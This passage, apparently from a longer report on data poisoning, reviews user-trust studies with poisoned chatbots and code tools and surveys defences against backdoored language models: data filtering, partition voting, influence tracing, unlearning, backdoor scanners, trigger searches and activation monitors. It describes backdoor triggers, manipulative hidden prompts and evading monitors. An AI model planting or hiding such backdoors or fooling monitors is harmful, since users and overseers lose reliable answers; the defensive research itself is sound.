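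For surprise, classifiers trained on different datasets ranked the texts differently, with a correlation of only 0.33 in one comparison. No adjustment that keeps the texts in the same order can fix this. When the classifiers were applied to two collections of tweets from 2016 and 2017, they produced opposite results about which collection showed more surprise. A published trend can therefore depend on which dataset the researchers chose.

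### Translating before classifying

Analysts who study several languages often translate everything into English and use one English classifier. Any mistranslation then becomes part of the classifier's input. If translation reverses the sentiment of a share $m$ of the texts and the classifier misjudges a share $e$ independently, the final label is wrong in

$$m(1-e) + e(1-m) = m + e - 2me$$

of cases. With 5% reversed and 10% misjudged, that is 14%. The errors almost add up, except in the 0.5% of texts where the classifier's mistake happens to undo the translator's.

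For rare categories, the direction of the translation errors matters more. Suppose that the 10,000 posts were in another language, and that translation makes 20% of the hateful ones sound harmless. The original classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts whose meaning survives and flags 5% of the rest:

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.73$$

The classifier now catches 365 hateful posts instead of 450. With the 475 false alarms, it flags 840 posts. Correcting that count with the old error rates puts the share of hateful posts at 4.0% instead of 5%.

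Translation can also turn harmless posts into threats, as Facebook's did with "good morning". If this happens to 1% of the harmless posts, the classifier flags about 556 of them instead of 475. The total rises to 921, close to the 925 expected without translation errors, and the corrected share is again about 5%. But the classifier still misses more hate speech and flags more harmless posts than it would if the translations were correct.

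These error rates differ between languages, so a comparison of hate speech in two countries may partly reflect differences in translation quality. The risk is greatest for smaller languages, whose translations tend to be worse. A repeated mistranslation of one name or phrase would distort the results for that subject only. To correct for these errors, researchers need a sample labelled by people who can read the original posts, and they must measure the combined error rates of the translator and the classifier. If a harmless post is mistranslated as a threat, annotators who see only the English will label it a threat, and a classifier that does the same will appear to be right.

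## What do wrong outputs do to users' trust?

Readers of a machine translation often can't check it against the original, and people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know. In experiments, many users miss errors in fluent text, and some act on outputs they doubt.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, here the expectation that a system will perform well when a mistake would have consequences. It differs from reliance, which is behaviour, such as sending a translation or following a chatbot's advice. Someone who distrusts a translation app may still rely on it abroad because they have nothing better.

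Trust is well placed when people rely on a system's correct outputs and not on its wrong ones. Suppose users accept 90% of a chatbot's correct answers and 90% of its false ones. If a scandal cuts both figures to 60%, users believe fewer falsehoods but are no better at telling them from the truth. An experiment that measures only whether trust rises or falls therefore can't show whether the change helped users.

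### Clumsy and fluent mistranslations

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, asked 89 people in the United States how much they trusted a translation system as they read five news passages. Participants rated their trust after reading each machine translation, and again after seeing a human translation of the same passage. The groups saw different machine translations only for the fourth passage. One group got a good translation, another a clumsy one with roughly the right meaning, and a third a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

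The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, or about 0.9 standard deviations, but trust recovered with the next good translation. The fluent but false translation cut trust by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants rated the false translation about the same before (3.00) and after (3.11) seeing the human version.

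The researchers never checked whether readers had understood the human version, so some may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed. The study also used only one passage of each kind. Half of the readers who understood all the good passages misunderstood the clumsy one, so readers may have trusted it less because it was hard to follow as well as because of its style.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested 452 visitors to a museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps by choosing which of two pictures matched each of her four messages. They saw each message in Spanish with an English translation, and two of the four translations contained an error. In one message the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English began "Write letters and signs". The right picture showed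 a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed odd English but not wrong meanings. Those who knew no Spanish rated right and wrong translations about the same, even when the English was as strange as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Visitors who didn't know Spanish well chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the errors did not significantly affect anyone's confidence in their choice.

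After each choice, visitors learned whether it was right, feedback that few people get outside an experiment. Those who had seen misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the tool again (2.90 on a five-point scale) than those who had seen translations whose wrong meaning did not affect the choice (3.00).

Planted translations can easily be fluent. "Stop refugees" reads as well as "help refugees". When Facebook mistranslated a greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew, Israeli police could not tell from the wording that it was an error.

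### Following advice despite doubts

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, came close to testing a poisoned chatbot on real users. They asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. For the last two of the five tasks, they secretly switched the chatbot to a model they had fine-tuned on bad advice, such as using passwords of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

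The researchers classed participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks with the sound model, but in only 11 of 28 with the poisoned one. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they lacked experience. Participants' prior knowledge made a difference. Five of six distrusted the chatbot when it advised them to switch off the screen lock or set a very long delay before it came on, while four of six trusted it when it advised them to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds safer but isn't.

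People were probably more compliant in the experiment than they would be at home, because they had no internet access to check the advice, had instructions to consult the chatbot, and were using a laptop that wasn't theirs. But the results show why people may trust a chatbot less without relying on it less.

Professionals can also accept poisoned output. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) poisoned a code-writing tool to suggest insecure code. They gave it to ten software developers and had another ten work without an AI tool.

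| Part of the work | Insecure code, no AI tool | Insecure code, poisoned tool | Accepted the planted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an encryption key | 44% | 100% | 90% |
| Choosing an encryption method | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| Querying a database | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Looking up an internet address | 20% | 70% | 70% |

Accepting planted code is not always worse than working unaided. In the database task, nearly everyone who worked without a tool made the same kind of mistake. In the other tasks, the poisoned tool made the code much less secure. Developers mostly checked whether the code worked, and it did. A third group used a poisoned tool that only completed lines they had begun to type. They accepted planted code in 30% to 40% of cases, partly because most had started by looking for examples online. Specialist knowledge did not help with the encryption key, since none of the eight security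 experts who used either tool chose a secure key.

### Losing trust after seeing errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people can also trust a system too little. In five studies, more than 2,300 people forecast how well business students would do or how many air passengers each American state would have. They then chose whether to stake a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, usually themselves.

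In the four studies that varied whether people saw the model's results, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. In the air passenger task, the humans' average error was nearly twice the model's. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither forecaster's results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

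Later research qualifies this result. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings may be compatible, because participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err were also more confident in it than in the human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Users of chatbots and translation tools can usually edit the output, which may make them more forgiving of errors.

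Participants in the 2015 studies saw the correct answer after every forecast, so they could tell when a forecast was wrong. A reader who never learns that a translation was wrong has no such reason to lose trust in the system. The loss of trust also seems to depend on whether the person believed the error. Martindale and Carpuat describe a face recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people lost much more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

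### Corrections and apologies

When a chatbot makes an error, the source of the correction can affect how much people trust the chatbot afterwards. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim.

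| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (points on a 7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people trusted Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. The experiment does not quite show this, because they measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Trust in the self-correcting Drew may also have fallen, but by less.

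People can also mistake an ordinary error for deceit. One participant who saw Dr. Kerry correct the claim decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, 2025), 162 people compared chatbots' apologies for factual errors, made-up information and biased remarks. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake over routine or sympathetic ones, though this varied with the person and the situation. The study measured which apologies people liked rather than how much they trusted the chatbot.

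These repairs would be hard to apply to a poisoned chatbot. The researchers knew that the claim about spinach was false and wrote Drew's correction in advance, whereas a model that has learned a planted claim will often defend it, as in the experiments on false facts. A company also can't honestly explain an error until it knows the cause, and Google's brief statement about the Hong Kong mistranslation gave no explanation.

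### Warnings and statements of confidence

Warnings can protect people while they are still talking to a chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had hidden instructions in its prompt to lead them to a harmful belief, so the experiment did not involve poisoning. From the fourth exchange on, about half of the participants saw labels on manipulative replies, with explanations of the tactic and the hidden aim.

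Without warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, a difference of half a standard deviation. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but people's intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. In the group that saw warnings, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot still contained no resistance.

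The warnings were accurate because the software could read the chatbot's record of the tactics it planned to use. A program the researchers built to detect manipulation without that record did little better than chance. A poisoned model would probably leave no such record, since the false answer comes from its parameters. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether people can tell justified warnings from false alarms.

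A chatbot can state how confident it is in each answer. If it bases this on its model's probabilities, it will probably overstate its confidence in planted falsehoods, because training on the poisoned examples raises the probabilities of those falsehoods.

### Too much trust in a poisoned answer

No published study appears to have tracked users' trust in a system with targeted poisoning, so the likely effects are inferences from the experiments above.

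Targeted poisoning leaves most outputs sound, so experience gives users no reason to be cautious about the poisoned subject. Suppose that a share $s$ of a user's questions concern that subject and that the chatbot always answers them falsely. The chance of getting at least one false answer in $n$ questions is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If one question in 1,000 is about the poisoned subject, a user who asks 200 questions has an 18% chance of getting a planted answer. If users recognise only one planted answer in ten, the chance of noticing one is about 2%. A chatbot that gets 5% of other questions wrong would also give this user about ten ordinary wrong answers, compared with an average of 0.2 planted ones, so the poisoning would barely change the user's impression of the chatbot's accuracy.

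Published accuracy figures would not help either, because targeted poisoning hardly changes them. Lit and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less after they had seen how accurate the model was in practice. A system with targeted poisoning would seem reliable both from its stated accuracy and from the user's own experience.

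People who know least about a subject are most at risk. In the laptop experiment, participants caught bad advice mainly when it contradicted something they already knew. Planted claims that sound plausible also persist the longest in models, so the most lasting falsehoods are probably hard for users to spot. With obvious failures such as Tay's tweets, anyone reading can at least tell that something is wrong.

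### Too little trust after an incident

News of an attack could make people distrust correct answers. No published study appears to have measured trust after users learned that someone had poisoned a system. Lit and colleagues told their participants about the switch to the second model, but only after asking them about trust.

The closest evidence comes from *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023), in which 430 people saw labelled faces from the training data of a supposed emotion-reading AI. The labels were either all correct or half wrong. People who saw the wrong labels rated the data about 3 points less credible on a seven-point scale, and those who found the data less credible tended to trust the AI less.

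Some participants then saw the AI classify four faces correctly. Among people who thought poorly of the training data, estimated trust in the AI's competence was 4.61 out of 7 for those who saw these results and 3.37 for those who saw none. A few correct outputs thus seem to have made up for much of the bad impression. After a poisoning incident, correct answers on other subjects might also restore trust, even if the poisoned subject had not been fixed. The comparison is loose, because nobody described the wrong labels as sabotage and they were not confined to one subject.

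Distrust can also spread to other systems. After Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, participants trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, whether or not they had seen warnings. The study had no comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot, so other causes might explain part of the decline.

A general loss of trust protects users poorly against targeted poisoning. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are planted falsehoods and the rest are correct. If alarmed users disregard a fifth of all answers at random, they avoid 2 of the false ones and lose 1,998 correct ones. If they disregard only answers about the affected subject, they avoid all 10 and lose far fewer correct answers. Some attackers want people to give up on a system, which was the aim of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Such attackers may therefore gain more from publicity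 about the poisoning than from the poisoned outputs.

To limit the damage, a company would have to tell users which subjects are affected. It may not know, because the harm can spread to related subjects, as it did in the medical experiment.

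## How can poisoned examples be found and their effect limited?

To tell users which subjects are affected, a company must first find the poisoned examples or their effects. Li and colleagues sort the defences into those that work before, during and after training. Removing poisoned examples before training saves the most work, because the model then needs no repair. But they are hardest to find at that stage, because the model has not yet given a wrong answer that would show developers what to look for.

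### Records, checksums and comments

Developers who record the address and date of every page they collect can later delete everything from a hostile site. The records don't show which sites are hostile, so they help mainly after someone has discovered an attack.

Checksums, such as the hashes that some image datasets now include, reveal later changes to a file but cannot detect text that was already false when the publisher collected it.

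Graf and colleagues suggest using such records as a filter. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. They could also compare snapshots of a page and treat recently added comments as riskier. Or they could separate comments from the main text and either drop them or filter them separately, so that a false comment no longer benefits from the good article above it. But dropping all comments would lose many honest answers and discussions. The researchers did not test how much poison any of these measures would remove.

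Website owners could help too. The blogging software WordPress ran on 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, and their test copies accepted anonymous comments by default. Changing that default could close many comment forms to anonymous users at once.

### Why a plausible falsehood passes the filters

The usual filters judge a text's form, not its truth. Some also discard text with a high perplexity, the measure of unpredictability used earlier to detect gibberish. Suppose a 200-token passage has a perplexity of 20, and someone replaces one correct word with a false one that is 100 times less probable. If the other probabilities stay the same, the new perplexity is

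$$20 \times 100^{1/200} \approx 20.5$$

Filtering out improbable text can remove poisoned examples made of random characters, because nearly every token in them is improbable. It can't reliably catch a plausible falsehood, which may contain only one unlikely word, because ordinary pages differ from one another by far more than that. Deduplication doesn't help either if the attacker words each copy differently.

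To check whether a text is true, a program needs something to compare it with. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies models that summarise documents, so its program can compare each summary with the original. It estimates how well the document supports the summary, which can expose an altered name, date or number. Translations can also be checked against the source sentence, but most web pages have no such source. For drugs and diseases, the medical knowledge graph described earlier can be used instead, but few other subjects have one.

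Developers can also ask a language model to look for suspicious examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) found that this stopped standard kinds of poison. However, one kind survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack. In most of their tests they poisoned the entire fine-tuning set, which few outside attackers could do. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack.

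### Searching for wrong labels

Developers can search labelled data for examples where a trained classifier disagrees with the label, as Northcutt and colleagues did with film reviews. Their program has a classifier predict the labels of texts it was not trained on, as Meta's method for finding trolls does.

It then sets each category's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that category on texts with that label. If the average for "negative" is 0.70, a review labelled "positive" is suspect when the classifier gives "negative" a probability of at least 0.70. Separate thresholds allow for categories to which the classifier usually gives lower probabilities.

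People still have to check the results, because about 45% of the IMDB reviews that the program flagged were false alarms.

The method is best at finding scattered errors, which do the least harm. It works less well against targeted poisoning, because the classifier that checks the labels also learns from the poisoned examples. If a developer divided the data from the film experiment, with its 50 false examples about *No Time to Die*, into ten parts, each classifier would train on nine of the parts. These would contain about 45 of the false examples, probably enough to make the classifier agree with the other five. Poisoned examples with correct labels would not look suspicious at all.

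### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took a different approach that limits the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the training set into, say, 101 parts, using a fixed rule based on each example's content.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Have all 101 classifiers label each new text, and choose the label with the most votes.

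Each added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If $n_1$ classifiers choose the winning label and $n_2$ choose the runner-up, the number of added examples that cannot change the result is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 70 votes against 31, this gives 19. Even if 19 poisoned examples reached 19 different classifiers and changed every one of their votes, the original label would still win by 51 to 50. A twentieth could reverse the result.

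This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, so plausible wording doesn't help the attacker. But it is weak when the vote is close. A vote of 52 to 49 is safe against only one added example. In Levine and Feizi's tests, at least half of the pictures of handwritten digits were safe against more than 500 added examples. For small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the figure was nine.

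The method suits classifiers because they take little compute to train and their output is one of a few labels. It still reduces accuracy, since each classifier is trained on only about 1% of the data, for example about 248 of 25,000 film reviews.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote has much greater drawbacks for large language models. If developers split 11 trillion tokens among 101 models, each would get about 109 billion, less than the 140 billion that Souly and colleagues used for a model with only 7 billion parameters. All 101 models would have to run for every answer, and their answers would rarely match word for word, so a program could not simply count votes. An attacker with 250 poisoned documents could also reach all 101 models. The guarantee would then no longer hold, even if the two or three documents each model received were too few to change it.

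Fine-tuning 101 copies of one pretrained model would take less computation, but any poison already in that model would affect every vote. Thota and Nilizadeh reject a related method, SISA, partly because developers must train on separate parts of the data from the start, so it cannot be applied to ordinary pretrained models.

### Testing names and phrases

After training, developers can ask a model the same questions about many people, companies and groups, and look for answers that differ without good reason. Developers of translation models can check translations of phrases such as "help refugees" in the same way.

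Asking a model about a list of names works well if the list includes the right one. *ToxScreen* presents a collection of about 800 deliberately backdoored models, some of them trained to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. In the most successful version at each of six model sizes, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. At the lowest of these rates, three independent questions would produce at least one negative answer 91% of the time. But *ToxScreen* describes this attack as the stealthiest in the collection, because a developer who doesn't suspect that name has no reason to ask about it.

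Testing more names helps but produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 100,000 names and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, people must review about 1,000 false alarms. A flagged name may also not be a sign of poisoning, because some public figures have bad reputations for good reason.

Changes in scores on general tests can be a weaker sign of poisoning. In *ToxScreen*, planting a backdoor usually changed average scores on four standard tests by no more than about 2.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points. The researchers could see this because they had trained a clean version of each model for comparison, which someone who downloads a suspicious model usually doesn't have.

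### Tracing an output to its training examples

If a model gives a suspicious answer, its developer can try to find the training examples responsible. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can do this for billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

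Here $z$ is a training example and $z'$ is the output being investigated. The formula compares their gradients, the directions in which training on each would push the parameters. $H$ describes how the slope of the loss changes with the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ corrects the comparison for this. A high score means that removing $z$ should make the output less likely.

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

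In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores identify the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or point of grammar, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain that fact or point of grammar.

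In earlier studies that the researchers cite, influence functions did not trace facts reliably. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the 500 highest-scoring documents included one that supported the model's answer in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, a keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact. An engineer investigating "Mordor" should therefore start by searching for the word. Influence functions are more useful for poison that doesn't contain the words it affects, such as the hidden film-review examples.

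Methods that rank training examples work better on fine-tuning data, where there are fewer examples to rank. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted instructions that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Their method placed more than 60% of the planted instructions in the top-ranked fifth of the data, compared with 44% for an older method and the 20% expected from a random order.

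Thota and Nilizadeh found 87% to 89% of their poisoned summaries in the top fifth. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top fifth would hold about 440 of them along with 1,560 clean ones, too many to delete. The researchers therefore ran further checks for reversed sentiment, abusive language, unsupported facts and biased descriptions of social groups. After these checks, 85% to 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. However, the checks matched the four kinds of poison that the researchers had planted, so they might miss a different kind.

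### Unlearning

The surest repair is to delete the poisoned examples and train the model again from the start, but this is expensive. Unlearning tries to reverse their effect on the existing model. Thota and Nilizadeh changed the parameters in the opposite direction from ordinary training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \sum_{i} \nabla L(x_i;\, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The sum covers a small group of detected examples $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Ordinary training uses a minus sign here to lower the loss, but the plus sign raises it, so the model becomes less likely to produce the poisoned summaries. Too many steps would damage the model's other abilities, so the researchers stopped if its score on clean summaries fell below 95% of the original.

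The method removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. Summary quality hardly changed. When the researchers designed the poison to escape detection, the removal rate fell to between 78% and 82%. The poison made up 2.5% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a few hundred documents hidden in a pretraining set.

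Unlearning also requires a list of poisoned examples. Without one, developers can train further on clean data, which removed false translations from older systems but left some backdoors in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, in which a program disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and the model is trained to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this made backdoors easier to remove even when the developers did not know the trigger.

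*ToxScreen* tested whether deleting parts of the network weakens backdoors. One backdoor stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, one type of component, cut its success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, some of the heaviest deletions made the attack more successful while reducing general knowledge scores to the level of guessing.

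### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different settings. Much of this text resembles training examples. The scanner looks for fragments that recur in it, then checks whether adding a fragment to ordinary prompts has three effects:

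- The model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes less random, because the planted response crowds out the alternatives.
- Its output differs sharply from its normal answer.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

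The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

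Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter on a site that hosts many models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It can't examine models available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The tests used backdoors added by fine-tuning, so the scanner may work less well on a model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens of other text.

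In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised poison in their own backdoored model. Their method instead trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones that produce the largest differences in internal activity.

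One of the researchers' suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter, and the method ranked prompts on that theme near the top. Across eight backdoored models, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant prompts came first. Random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The method gives people a list of prompts to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether a model is backdoored. It also depends on having prompts close enough to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few.

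### False triggers

A phrase can change a model's behaviour without being a planted trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. The post argues that searching for every possible backdoor will produce many false alarms, so a defender must know which behaviour to look for.

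*ToxScreen* tested such a search by adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what a real defender could do, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Three methods that had to construct a trigger themselves never found it.

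Some models misbehaved when the researchers added almost any token. One model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe called harmful messages safe with 97% of the random tokens, so finding the real trigger among them meant little. A further test, which measured how each token changed the link between the model's parameters and its behaviour, removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

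Triggers based on meaning are even harder to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028, assuming that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. They found the triggers in simple test models but not in more realistic ones. However, such backdoors can be detectable because they also respond to related inputs. In one *ToxScreen* model, a backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

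### Detecting a trigger in use

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The classifier scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Its training examples did not need to include the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

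That figure is not a false-alarm rate, which depends on how high a score must be to raise an alarm. An attacker who knows about the monitor might also train a backdoor to evade it. A monitor that detects sudden changes in behaviour may miss an ordinary falsehood the model has learned, which needs no trigger.

Monitoring a model's internal activity may also allow developers to block a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, and removing certain patterns could suppress the switch. The patterns that best detected the trigger did not always control the response, so removing one may not fix the model.

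Thota and Nilizadeh tested trained summarisation models without examining their internal workings. They made small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measured how often the summaries then left those sentences out. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to the changes as clean ones. The test identified every poisoned model without a false alarm, and still identified 95% to 98% of them when the attacks were designed to evade the defences. It relies on the tendency of summarisation models in particular to favour the start of a document.

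### What governments ask of developers

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data that AI systems use. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, keep records of where data came from, and use checksums and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes. It also recommends controlling access to data, encrypting it and checking training data for anomalies.

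Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025, asks developers to document how they obtained public training data, including the address of each page and when they collected it, because they may discover poison only after training, if at all. If someone later reports an attack, developers can check whether the affected pages are in their data. The code also asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that users can check that nobody has altered them. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification on the code later that year.

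These measures mainly protect data from tampering and make an attack easier to investigate. They help less against false text that an attacker publishes openly on a reliable site, because its source is genuine and its checksum is correct.
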